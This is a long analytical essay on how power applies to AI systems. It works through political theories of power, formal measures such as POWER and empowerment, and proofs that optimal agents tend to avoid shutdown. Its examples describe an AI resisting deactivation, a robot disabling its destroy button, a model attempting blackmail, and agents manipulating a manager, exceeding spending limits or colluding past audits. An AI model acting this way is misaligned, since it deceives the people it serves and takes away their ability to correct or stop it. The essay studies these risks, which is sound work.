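*The Concept of Power*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines power by its effect on behavior. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The definition doesn't mention A's will. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction where it usually goes straight ahead has power over the drivers, but a man on the pavement who commands everyone to drive on the right does not, because they were already doing so. Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, mainly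 to keep the subject manageable, but he counted offices and governments among the possible actors. An office keeps its power when its holder changes, so it is hard to see why a machine that does the work of the office should not qualify.

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argues that political scientists who study only who wins decisions will miss the issues that never come up for decision. If landlords can keep rent control off a town council's agenda, they never need to defeat it in a vote. The paper adds that a group can keep issues off the agenda without realizing it.

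Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, argues that this still leaves out the most effective kind of power, shaping what other people want. If A does this well enough, B has no complaint for an observer to find. Lukes first defined power as affecting people against their interests. He now prefers a broader definition, the ability to bring about significant effects by furthering one's own interests or by affecting other people's interests, for better or worse. He also requires that the powerful could have acted differently, because he thinks that saying someone has power means holding them at least partly responsible for what happens.

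Russell's definition describes power-to, and the rest mainly describe power-over. Lukes treats power-over as one kind of power-to, since getting others to comply is one of many things an agent might be able to do. The philosopher Peter Morriss also regards power as an ability. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, he accepts that people depend on each other for much of what they can do, but says this is a fact about society and not part of what "power" means. The purchasing agent has the power to buy timber only because somebody is willing to sell, but that doesn't give it power over the seller.

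### The four machines compared

| | Thermostat | Recommender | Purchasing agent | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Only if a setting is an intention | Over viewing time, not side effects | Yes | Yes, if they share a plan |
| Weber | No | A little | Over suppliers, not its manager | Yes, until someone stops them |
| Dahl | Only in trivial ways | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bachrach and Baratz | No | Yes | If it chooses what its manager sees | If they settle matters before people see them |
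| Lukes | No | Its owners do, more clearly | Probably | Probably |

The thermostat affects people, who take off their jumpers when the room warms up. But Lukes follows the philosopher Anthony Kenny in separating natural powers, such as the power of fire to burn wood, from powers that an agent can choose not to use, such as a person's power to speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly counts abilities as the kind of power that agents have, while objects have dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. Like fire, a thermostat can't choose not to use its power. If a landlord locks it at 15 °C, he has power over the tenants and exercises it through the thermostat.

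The recommender affects most users only slightly, but it has many users. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) distinguishes the degree of power over a person from its scope (how much of the person's life it covers) and its concentration (which depends on how many people are subject to it). If 10 million voters are evenly split between two candidates and a recommender gets one in every thousand of one candidate's supporters to switch, 5,000 people change their vote and the other candidate wins by 10,000 votes. Dahl's definition clearly covers this. Lukes would also ask whether the system could have acted differently. It would show other videos if it had other data, but it can't consider whether keeping people watching is a good idea, so responsibility falls on the company's staff, who can.

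The purchasing agent has more ways to influence people. Suppose it collects twelve quotes for oak and shows its manager three. She chooses freely among those, but it has already excluded nine suppliers, which is the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz describe. If it gets a reluctant supplier to cut a price by threatening to buy elsewhere, it has overcome resistance, as Weber requires. But it can do nothing if the manager cancels its login.

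Lukes allows that states, clubs and social movements can have power once their members can coordinate. Lazar distinguishes a group, which has some internal structure, from an aggregate, such as the users of Facebook. The accounts agents form a group if they can exchange messages and act on what they agree. An auditor who checked each agent's permissions separately would find that none could steal anything, and would miss the power they have together.

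### Having power without using it

The purchasing agent may never misuse its bank login, but it still has the power to do so. Lukes calls it the "exercise fallacy" to treat power as only its use. A clean record may reflect what an agent wants or how closely people watch it, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks power. The opposite mistake, the "vehicle fallacy", is to equate power with resources. The United States had military superiority in Vietnam and still could not get what it wanted there. The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that measuring power by resources is not always a fallacy. For an AI system, a list of its passwords and computers is at least a reasonable place to start measuring its power.

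Morriss also distinguishes "ableness", which is what an agent can do in its actual circumstances, from "ability", which is what it can do across a range of circumstances. If someone leaves the administrator's password in an email that the purchasing agent can read, the agent has the ableness to change its own spending limit, but only until the administrator changes the password. A more skilled agent might find another way in, which would give it an ability that doesn't depend on one person's carelessness.

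### Intentions, and how to recognise them

Dahl's measure of power does not depend on what the agent intends. He gives the example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn, though he would have stayed home if nobody had asked. Dahl calls this "negative power" and concedes that people don't ordinarily think of it as power. Lukes also accepts unintended power, such as that of pollsters who can influence an election without meaning to. He requires only that the people responsible could have foreseen the effect.

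If a recommender makes its users angrier because angry people watch for longer, the anger may be an unintended side effect. It does as much harm as it would if someone had intended it, so Lukes's broader definition is better for deciding whom to blame. Russell's is more useful for predicting what an agent will seek, because an agent has no reason to seek influence it can't direct. But intelligence can turn influence that an agent can't direct into influence that it can. A father who noticed that his son always did the opposite of what he asked could ask him to stay home whenever he wanted him out of the house.

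We can't fully trust what a machine tells us about its intentions, so we have to judge them partly by its behaviour. The thermostat will keep signalling for heat all winter if the boiler breaks, whereas the purchasing agent may respond to a failed payment by trying again, asking the supplier for different bank details, or writing to its manager. These actions have little in common except that each could get the supplier paid, so the simplest explanation is that the agent is trying to pay the supplier. Its behaviour so far doesn't show whether it wants the supplier paid or wants to follow its instructions, which would matter if the manager told it to stop.

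Some philosophers set a higher standard for having goals. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, discusses the view that a system has goals only if it "gives a damn", and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales takes the objection seriously, but thinks that future systems might meet the standard and that a weaker sense of having goals may be enough to justify worry. A purchasing agent, for example, can obtain timber without caring about it in the deeper sense.

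It can be just as hard to tell what the people subject to power want. A recommender system uses a user's clicks as evidence of her preferences, much as Dahl's colleagues used citizens' political behaviour as evidence of theirs. Lukes objects that the behaviour may itself result from power. The user may watch short videos because the system has shown her little else for a year. Lukes would ask what she would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, independently of whoever has power over her. That might mean asking her after a few months without the recommender.

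### Whose power it is when people delegate

Dahl asks who runs an imaginary XYZ Corporation, where the head of sales proposes every new policy to the president. The president then announces it and the top officials comply immediately, so anyone who saw only the announcements and the compliance would think the president was in charge. If an AI adviser made the proposals instead, the records would show a human president making all the decisions. To find out how much power the adviser has, we would need to know whether the president would recognise a bad proposal and what he would do with one.

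Lazar thinks a system is just a tool if it applies rules that people programmed, or if the people who deploy it have effective control over it. A system may exercise power itself if it learned how to behave and works at a speed and scale that nobody can effectively control. His rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, can do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users.

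An agent can have power without passing this test, and Lazar doesn't claim otherwise. A prison guard, for example, has power over the prisoners even if the warden controls everything the guard does. A company and its machine can likewise both have power over the same person. Lazar describes how a model's refusal to produce certain images, such as one using a celebrity's face, takes an option away from the user. The company is using the model to govern its customers.

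Power can also pass from a person to a machine without either of them trying to make it happen. At first the furniture company's manager reads every order and can cancel the agent's login in a minute, so she is in effect lending it her power. After a year she has stopped reading the orders, so she could still cancel the login but wouldn't know when to. After three years the agent has the same permissions as on its first day, but nobody else remembers which suppliers are reliable, and cancelling the login would stop production.

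Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something like this could happen to whole societies. In their account, as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, people could gradually lose a great deal of power to machines that never wanted it, with no abrupt takeover. Voting and consumer choice, for example, might give people less control than before.

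### Permission, authority and ability

The purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to £20,000 on an order. It is able to spend much more if the limit appears only in its instructions and the bank will pay any amount. An agent that asks its manager for a higher limit and one that guesses her password are both seeking power, but only the first leaves the decision to her.

Authority can also give an agent abilities. A timber merchant sends a lorry when the agent places an order because it expects the agent's company to pay. If the company announces that the agent no longer acts for it, merchants will ignore the agent's orders, although the agent's bank login will work until somebody cancels it. Weber distinguishes authority from other kinds of power. A large bank may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel because they depend on it, but that dependence alone doesn't give it authority over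 them. It would have authority if they obeyed its orders simply because it had issued them, and at least partly accepted its right to issue them.

An agent without authority can still make people comply. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, Russell's coffee robot uses force when it disables the person, because it leaves the person no choice. The version of Claude that tried to blackmail its supervisor attempted coercion, which works by threat. The purchasing agent manipulates its manager if it hides nine quotes to steer her choice and she doesn't realise it.

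Weber observed that rulers and their officials often appear as the servants of the people they rule, and he thought this did not disprove that they were rulers. Calling an AI system an assistant is similarly weak evidence about who is in control. Weber also used the word "discipline" for prompt, automatic obedience that comes from habit. A manager who has approved the agent's last four hundred orders without reading them is close to this, even though the agent has only made suggestions.

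### When a machine's gain is people's loss

Bales asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it. He notes that the usual argument for instrumental convergence concerns power-to, which one agent can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more as well. Domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over someone, always has a victim. Arguing directly from "AI will gain power" to "people will lose it" confuses power-to with domination.

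Bales separates domination from two other losses. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. People could suffer one without the other. In one of his scenarios, AI systems leave most of the Earth's resources to people and use the rest of the Milky Way for a civilisation of their own. People might live very well on Earth and still have a say in almost nothing that happens.

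Bales points out that an AI system has reason to seek power over people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to control them but still needs their labour or is at risk from their interference. A much stronger system could do the work better itself and would be at little risk from people. Even within the zone, trade may serve it better than force, as it often does for countries, because people would resist force and might have other AI systems helping them.

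AI systems could also harm people without giving anyone orders, by taking resources that people need. A system that takes land and energy for a goal with no limit may leave people too little to live on. This harm doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, so it is the more serious worry about a system far stronger than people. But it requires the system to have goals that are very large in scale or reach far into the future. Bales finds the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions about such systems are true, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

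Bales mostly discusses domination that AI systems actively exercise. He also cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that we should want to avoid AI systems that could control us, even if they never do. If Sparrow is right, evidence that a powerful AI system is kind should do little to reassure us.

### Is intelligence a kind of power?

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals, is very close to Bertrand Russell's definition of power. Under these definitions, more intelligent agents almost automatically have more power, and the claim that they want power means little more than that they want to be better at getting what they want. The main difference, illustrated by the genius in a locked cell and the dull king, is that intelligence covers many environments, including ones the agent will never enter. In Morriss's terms, intelligence is therefore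 closer to ability, while the power an agent has on a given day is closer to ableness.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) separate capability from power more sharply. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. There is some historical support for this, since a person born today has much the same brain as one born ten thousand years ago but can cross an ocean in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" incoherent once capability and power are separated. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence assume that more capable models will inevitably be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

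People can therefore limit a system's power without making it less intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The larger firm applied this idea when it divided the accounts work among three agents. The division works as long as the agents don't cooperate against the firm.

Intelligence still matters when power comes from tools. People had to invent the tools, and a chimpanzee in the cockpit of an airliner can't fly it across the ocean. If the furniture company gave its bank login to the thermostat, nothing would happen, because the login gives power only to something that can use it. A more skilled agent can do more with it.

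Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", as quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply. Their view is harder to accept for a system like the purchasing agent, which compares suppliers, bargains with them and looks for another way when a payment fails. People decide how much access such a system starts with, but whether it stays within those limits depends partly on whether it can find or make its own tools, as people did.

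## How an artificial agent's power can be measured

Narayanan and Kapoor advise giving an AI system only the access its task requires. A company that follows this advice needs some way to tell how much power each piece of access brings. Some measures of power cover what an agent could bring about from its present position, and others how much its actions change what another agent does.

### POWER

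Turner and colleagues' measure, which they write in capitals, depends on how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines it for a Markov decision process as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

- R is one possible goal. It gives every state a reward, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s.
- V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent with this goal would collect if it started in s and acted as well as possible.
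- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect.
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per move. Otherwise the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.
- E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose an agent could be in one of three places: Off, Room A or Room B. Off is permanent, meaning the agent can never leave it. From Room A the agent can move to either of two other permanent states, and from Room B to any of three more. The reward for each of the six permanent states is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

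Suppose the reward for Off is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. Collecting 0.6 on every move is worth 6 in total. Subtracting the first 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives back the reward per move, 0.6. The POWER of Off is therefore the average of one random reward, which is 1/2. In Room A the agent can pick the better of two states, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. In Room B it can pick the best of three, which averages 3/4.

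An agent in Off can't do anything, yet its POWER is 1/2, because it gets an average reward without trying. So it would be wrong to say that Room B gives one and a half times as much power as Off. Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. (That doesn't settle which action most agents would choose.)

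### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure that doesn't involve goals. Polani later explained it at length with Christoph Salge and Cornelius Glackin in *Empowerment* (2013), which defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later.

A channel is anything that can carry a message, such as a telegraph wire, and its capacity is the most information it can carry. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later sensor readings. This is the most information the agent could send, through its choice of actions alone, to someone who sees only those readings. Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

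In Off, the readings are the same whatever the agent does, so its empowerment is 0. In Room A it can choose between two states, which gives it 1 bit. In Room B it can choose among three, which gives it log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, when there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

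With noise, the calculation is

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)].

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later reading, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows which action the agent took. The maximum is over how often the agent might pick each action. Suppose an agent in Room A ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time. If it picks the two actions equally often, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0.47 bits, so its empowerment is only 0.53 bits. POWER falls much less, from 0.67 to 0.63, because the wrong state still has some reward.

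Empowerment also depends on what the sensors can register. If two of Room B's three states looked the same to the agent, it would have 1 bit there, no more than in Room A. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats what to register as a choice, and selects the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control. Empowerment is hard to calculate for a complicated machine. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the usual method as needing too much computation for a robot to run while it is working, and proposes a faster one.

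### How goals, patience and skill change the numbers

Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on which goals we think the agent might have. The table shows how the three places score when the spread of goals changes.

| | Off | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| POWER, one permanent state worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| POWER, one permanent state worth 0 and the rest 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
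| POWER, only Off worth anything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Empowerment, whatever the goals | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

In the second and third rows, the special state is equally likely to be any of the six. A third option helps an agent a lot if it wants only one state, but not at all if it only wants to avoid one, because two options are already enough for that. If we know that the agent wants only to be off, Off has the most POWER. This is mathematically sound, but odd for a machine that can't do anything. Empowerment gives the more natural answer there, but we can't use it to tell which room would suit a particular agent.

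POWER also depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent is in a corridor that leads only to Room B, and Room B itself has a random reward like the others, the corridor's POWER is (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4. This is 0.725 when γ is 0.9, more than in Room A, but only 0.625 when γ is 0.5. Empowerment depends on how many moves ahead we choose to look. In the corridor, it is 0 bits after one move and 1.58 bits after two. Turner and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary, and describe a state whose empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of moves is odd or even. They also object that an agent can have more control over its route without having more control over where it ends up. A version of empowerment that covers the whole route avoids this second problem.

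By both measures, an agent can have power that it doesn't know how to use. For every lottery there is a ticket you could buy that would win, but nobody would say you have the power to win. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* therefore includes a version of POWER based on the best plan the agent knows about instead of the best plan there is. Suppose that two of the three exits from Room B have locks with an astronomical number of possible codes. For an agent that doesn't know the codes, Room B is worth 1/2, the same as Off, and Room A is better. Once the agent has worked out the codes, Room B is worth 3/4.

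This is one way intelligence can increase an agent's power without anyone giving it anything new. It can also change which moves count as seeking power, because an agent without the codes gains power by going to Room A, while an agent with them gains more by going to Room B.

### Influence over another agent

Neither measure shows how much of an agent's power is power over somebody else. Dahl measured this kind of power by how much one agent changes the probability that another does something. For example, if a user picks option A 80% of the time when an AI adviser recommends it and 30% of the time when the adviser recommends against it, the adviser's power over that choice is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A difference of 1 would mean complete control over the choice.

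We can also measure how much information the advice carries about what the user does. If the adviser gives recommendations and warnings equally often, the user picks option A 55% of the time, so our uncertainty about the user's choice is 0.99 bits. Knowing the advice lowers this to 0.72 bits after a recommendation and 0.88 bits after a warning, or 0.80 on average. The advice therefore carries 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19 bits.

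Dahl's difference and the information in bits can disagree. An adviser that always recommends option A carries no information, because its advice never varies, but Dahl's difference is 0.5 if the user picks A 80% of the time and a warning would have cut that to 30%. If the user were contrary, picking A 30% of the time when advised to and 80% when advised against it, Dahl's difference would be −0.5. The information would still be 0.19 bits, because it measures how strongly the user's choices depend on the advice but not in which direction.

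Both figures measure power only if the advice *causes* the difference. An adviser that is good at predicting people might recommend option A mainly to those who were going to pick it anyway. Its records could then show the same 80% and 30% even if everyone ignored its advice. Its owners could test whether the advice changes people's choices by giving some users advice chosen at random.

Researchers who train groups of AI agents have used influence of this kind as a reward. In a method by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, an agent considers the other actions it could have taken and estimates how a second agent would have responded to each. Its reward is larger the further its actual action shifts the second agent's behaviour from the average of those responses. In the example, the adviser's reward would be about 0.20 bits for a recommendation and 0.18 for a warning, which average to the same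 0.19. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) contrasts several such measures. One, designed for companions in computer games, includes a "transfer capacity" between the companion and the player. Capacity covers what an agent could do as well as what it does, so an adviser that always recommends option A would still have the capacity to influence the user, even though its advice contained no information.

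### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Having power over someone doesn't always reduce that person's own power. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each could get any pizza on the menu, so each has absolute power over the order. They couldn't all use that power at once to order different pizzas, but none of them is taking power from the others. Tarsney thinks that when people want different things and won't defer, one person's power at least partly limits other people's.

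To calculate POWER for several agents, we also have to say what the others want and how they will act. Imagine that a person and an AI agent share Room B's three options, and that only one of them can choose. If the person chooses, her POWER is 0.75. If the agent chooses, the result for her depends on how its goals relate to hers:

| The agent's goals | Agent's POWER | Person's POWER |
|---|---|---|
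| It wants whatever she wants | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated to hers | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Opposite to hers | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the last row, an option worth 0.9 to the agent is worth 0.1 to her, so one can gain only if the other loses. She would do better if someone picked an option at random. In the middle row, she loses as much as if she had been put in Off, even though the agent isn't hostile.

In the top row, she keeps her power only if the agent would change its choice when she changed her mind. If it just happens to want the same thing today, she gets what she wants without controlling the outcome, like the passenger whose ship is heading for the right port. To tell these cases apart, we have to vary her goals while keeping the agent's actual way of responding to them. Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower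 others.

Two agents can also both gain power while the gap between them grows. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe a robot that does research for people and tells them everything it finds. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, it will gain more power than the people do. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, since the people are better off than before. It could become a problem if the robot and the people later wanted different things.

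*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether helping one person takes power from another. The researchers put a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. The assistant was trained only to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by working out what the user wanted. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment, measured over the next three moves, with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

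The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how it had learned to help. Some assistants blocked the bystander's route with boxes. One left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The 96% figure came from assistants that worked out the user's goals and could freeze the bystander for three moves. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants that could also freeze the bystander but were trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in only 27% of layouts, fewer than some weaker assistants.

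The obvious remedy is to train the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues did this, the bystander did better in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had caused harm, and no worse in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, as we should expect if the two people were competing for the same narrow passages. The experiment used a very small grid, so it doesn't show how common such passages are elsewhere.

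### Measuring the power that people keep

If the worry about AI is that people will lose power, it may be more useful to measure their power than the machine's. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to preserve and increase human power, and have designed a measure for this purpose. It is based on the chance that a person would attain each of many possible goals if she pursued it:

power = log₂ [C(1)² + C(2)² + … + C(n)²].

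C(1) is her chance of attaining the first goal, reduced for delay, and C(2) to C(n) are the same for the other goals. Someone who is certain to get whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power. If we count only the six permanent states as goals and ignore the delay, a person has 0 bits in Off, 1 bit in Room A and 1.58 bits in Room B, the same as her empowerment in each case.

The two measures differ when the results of her choices are uncertain. Suppose she chooses between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because the outcome shows which coin she chose. But she has only a 50% chance of getting any particular outcome she might want. The new measure squares these chances, which makes reliable options count for more, so it gives her log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

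People also make mistakes. Suppose a user is 20 times as likely to pick the menu item she wants as any other given item. With 5 items, she gets the one she wants 83% of the time and has 1.8 bits of power. Her power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 items. With 100, she gets the one she wants only 17% of the time, and her power falls to 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI system designed to maximise empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while one designed to maximise their measure would stop adding options before the menu became overwhelming.

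This realism requires a model of how the person behaves. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the measure assumes that people expect the worst of a robot, except where it has committed itself. This assumption, which isn't meant to be realistic, gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons properly, because people can do more when they know how it will respond. If the model of people's behaviour is wrong, the robot's estimate of their power could rise while their real power declines.

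When Heitzig and Potham add up the power of several people, they give the most weight to whoever has the least. At one setting, if a person loses their last yes-or-no choice, no gain by one other equally powerful person can make up for it. In one of their models, a person can press one button to pause a robot or another to destroy it. A robot that wants to increase her power will usually let her pause it but disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive her of its help. So a robot that cares only about human power might still resist people, as Bostrom's argument about survival predicts.

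Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that empowerment can badly mislead a system meant to help someone. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and gets three moves. With the first interface, she can flip one of seven switches or none on each move, but she can't reach any of the four goals. She has 8 choices per move and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment. With the second interface, the switches do nothing, but she can reach any of the four goals on any of the three moves. Including the case where she does nothing, that makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the first interface.

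Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine a third measure, "goal revelation", which is how much someone could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. If someone rewires a two-button device so that each button does the other's job, an observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out what the user wanted. Goal revelation therefore stays high even though the user now gets the wrong thing every time, which is the same problem as with the contrary user. The researchers prove that empowerment and goal revelation must both be high if people can reliably attain their goals, but that neither guarantees attainment. Even in 1,000 randomly generated environments with no trick interfaces, empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state only 58% of the time.

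Their result could still help people to monitor an AI system in use. It requires only how often users get what they wanted and how often they would get it by chance. If these are 90% and 25%, the outcomes carry at least 1.37 bits of information about the users' goals. If the success rate falls to 60%, the minimum is 0.40 bits. A steady fall could be an early sign of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. However, someone would have to record what users wanted, and the developers couldn't also train the system to raise the number, because that would make the measurement unreliable.

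### What the measures leave out

| | Intent | Legitimacy | Scale | Unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Averages over possible goals | Missed | Only through the rewards | Counted |
| Empowerment | Missed | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Dahl's difference | Missed | Missed | One choice at a time | Needs a test |
| Information in actual behaviour | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | Covers possible goals | Missed | Every goal counts equally | Counted |

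Suppose the furniture company's purchasing agent could place 8 different orders within its £20,000 limit, and 1,024 if it ignored the limit. Its empowerment is 10 bits, whether or not the company would approve of the orders. An auditor could repeat the calculation using only the permitted orders, which gives 3 bits. The difference of 7 bits would show how far the agent could exceed its authority, but the auditor would first have to know what the agent is allowed to do.

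The problem of scale is harder to fix. An agent that can set ten light switches has 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can decide whether to start a war has only 1. Influence over many people can also look negligible. For the recommender that swung an election by getting one supporter in a thousand to switch, Dahl's difference is only 0.001 per person and the information is about 0.0005 bits. Turner and colleagues' POWER can reflect the stakes, since a war can have a much larger reward or penalty than a light switch. But somebody has to choose those rewards, and two people who choose differently could disagree about which agent is more powerful.

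The company could not use any of these measures to tell whether the purchasing agent wants to exceed its limit. A loyal agent and a disloyal one with the same skills and the same bank login would have the same POWER and empowerment. Records of their behaviour might distinguish them, but not if the disloyal agent is waiting for a better opportunity.

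## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Several researchers have used proofs to study whether an agent will seek power when its goals are unknown. They draw the goals at random and work out what the agent would probably do.

### What "most goals" means

The best-known proofs are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. An example shows how they work. An agent is in a hall with doors to Off, Room A and Room B. Off is a permanent state, Room A leads to two others, and Room B leads to three more. All six have independent random rewards. A very patient agent ignores rewards along the way because it will spend nearly all its time wherever it ends up, so it takes the door that leads to the best of the six states. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses Off with probability 1/6, Room A with probability 1/3 and Room B with probability 1/2.

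Those figures are based on the assumption that the rewards are independent and follow the same distribution. To avoid this assumption, Turner and colleagues compare places by relabelling them. Room B "contains a copy" of Room A if swapping some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do from Room A into something it could do from Room B. We can do this by swapping the two rooms, and swapping Room A's two exits with two of Room B's. Room A doesn't contain a copy of Room B, because it has too few exits.

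"Most goals" also has a technical meaning. Any six different rewards can be assigned to the six permanent states in 720 ways. The best state in Room B has a higher reward than the best state in Room A in 432 of these arrangements, and a lower one in the other 288. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, with one vote for each arrangement.

Their proof shows that Room A can never win such a vote. Applying the swap to any arrangement that favours Room A moves Room A's best reward to Room B and leaves Room A with only lower rewards, so the new arrangement favours Room B. Every vote for Room A therefore has a matching vote for Room B. Room B also gets 144 unmatched votes, from arrangements in which the best of the five rewards is at the exit that the swap doesn't change.

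This reasoning works for any set of rewards, though the vote can tie if some rewards are equal. It doesn't show that most agents people might actually build would choose Room B. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every arrangement equally is a choice, and that designers may be more likely to produce some arrangements than others.

### Why shutdown comes out badly

Off is the best state in only 120 of the 720 arrangements. Formal models usually represent shutdown as a single permanent state, and Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their average reward tend not to end up in any particular permanent state when they could reach several others.

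The same is true of each of Room B's exits, and of each spot in a room where a robot could stand still forever, so it has nothing to do with a fear of death. The robot probably won't settle on the exact centre, because there are so many other spots, but it can cross the centre on its way to one of them. An agent can't pass through Off on its way to somewhere else, so agents of this kind tend to avoid Off altogether.

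Turner and colleagues illustrate the point with the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player could die at once or go on to reach any of 1,000 other permanent states, and the rewards were independent and random, dying at once would be best for only one goal in 1,001. Most of these goals would have nothing to do with the game's normal scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could.

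The shutdown result depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cares only about its next move compares the reward for Off with the rewards for being in Room A and Room B. If the room rewards are random too, it chooses Off one time in three, twice as often as the patient agent does.

Seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense isn't always the best choice for most goals, even for a patient agent. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of goals and the second for two thirds. POWER is an average, so a large benefit for a few goals can raise it even if a different action is better for most goals. The action that leads to more POWER is also best for most goals at a fork where each path leads to its own set of permanent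 states and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

### Dreamland

Thorstad tests this way of counting with "Dreamland", an imaginary place with a great many states. An agent there can move freely among the states but can never leave, and it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If we add Dreamland to the example as a fourth door leading to ten permanent states, there are 16 permanent states in total, so on average, out of every 16 patient random agents, ten go to Dreamland, three to Room B, two to Room A and one to Off.

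Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, since designers need only teach their agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, they abandon the method of counting separate states that made shutdown look unlikely. When all ten Dreamland states have the same reward, there are only seven different rewards to compare, and one agent in seven goes to Dreamland. But Room B's three exits may also be too alike to count separately.

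The second reply seems better, and a defender can add that an agent outside Dreamland could presumably count sheep whenever it liked, while an agent inside could do nothing else. The agent outside can therefore bring about more *different* things, however finely we divide up the sheep-counting. But this is a claim about the world, and we can't derive it from a diagram of states. Dreamland would also be a poor safeguard, because five of the 16 agents still go to Room A or Room B.

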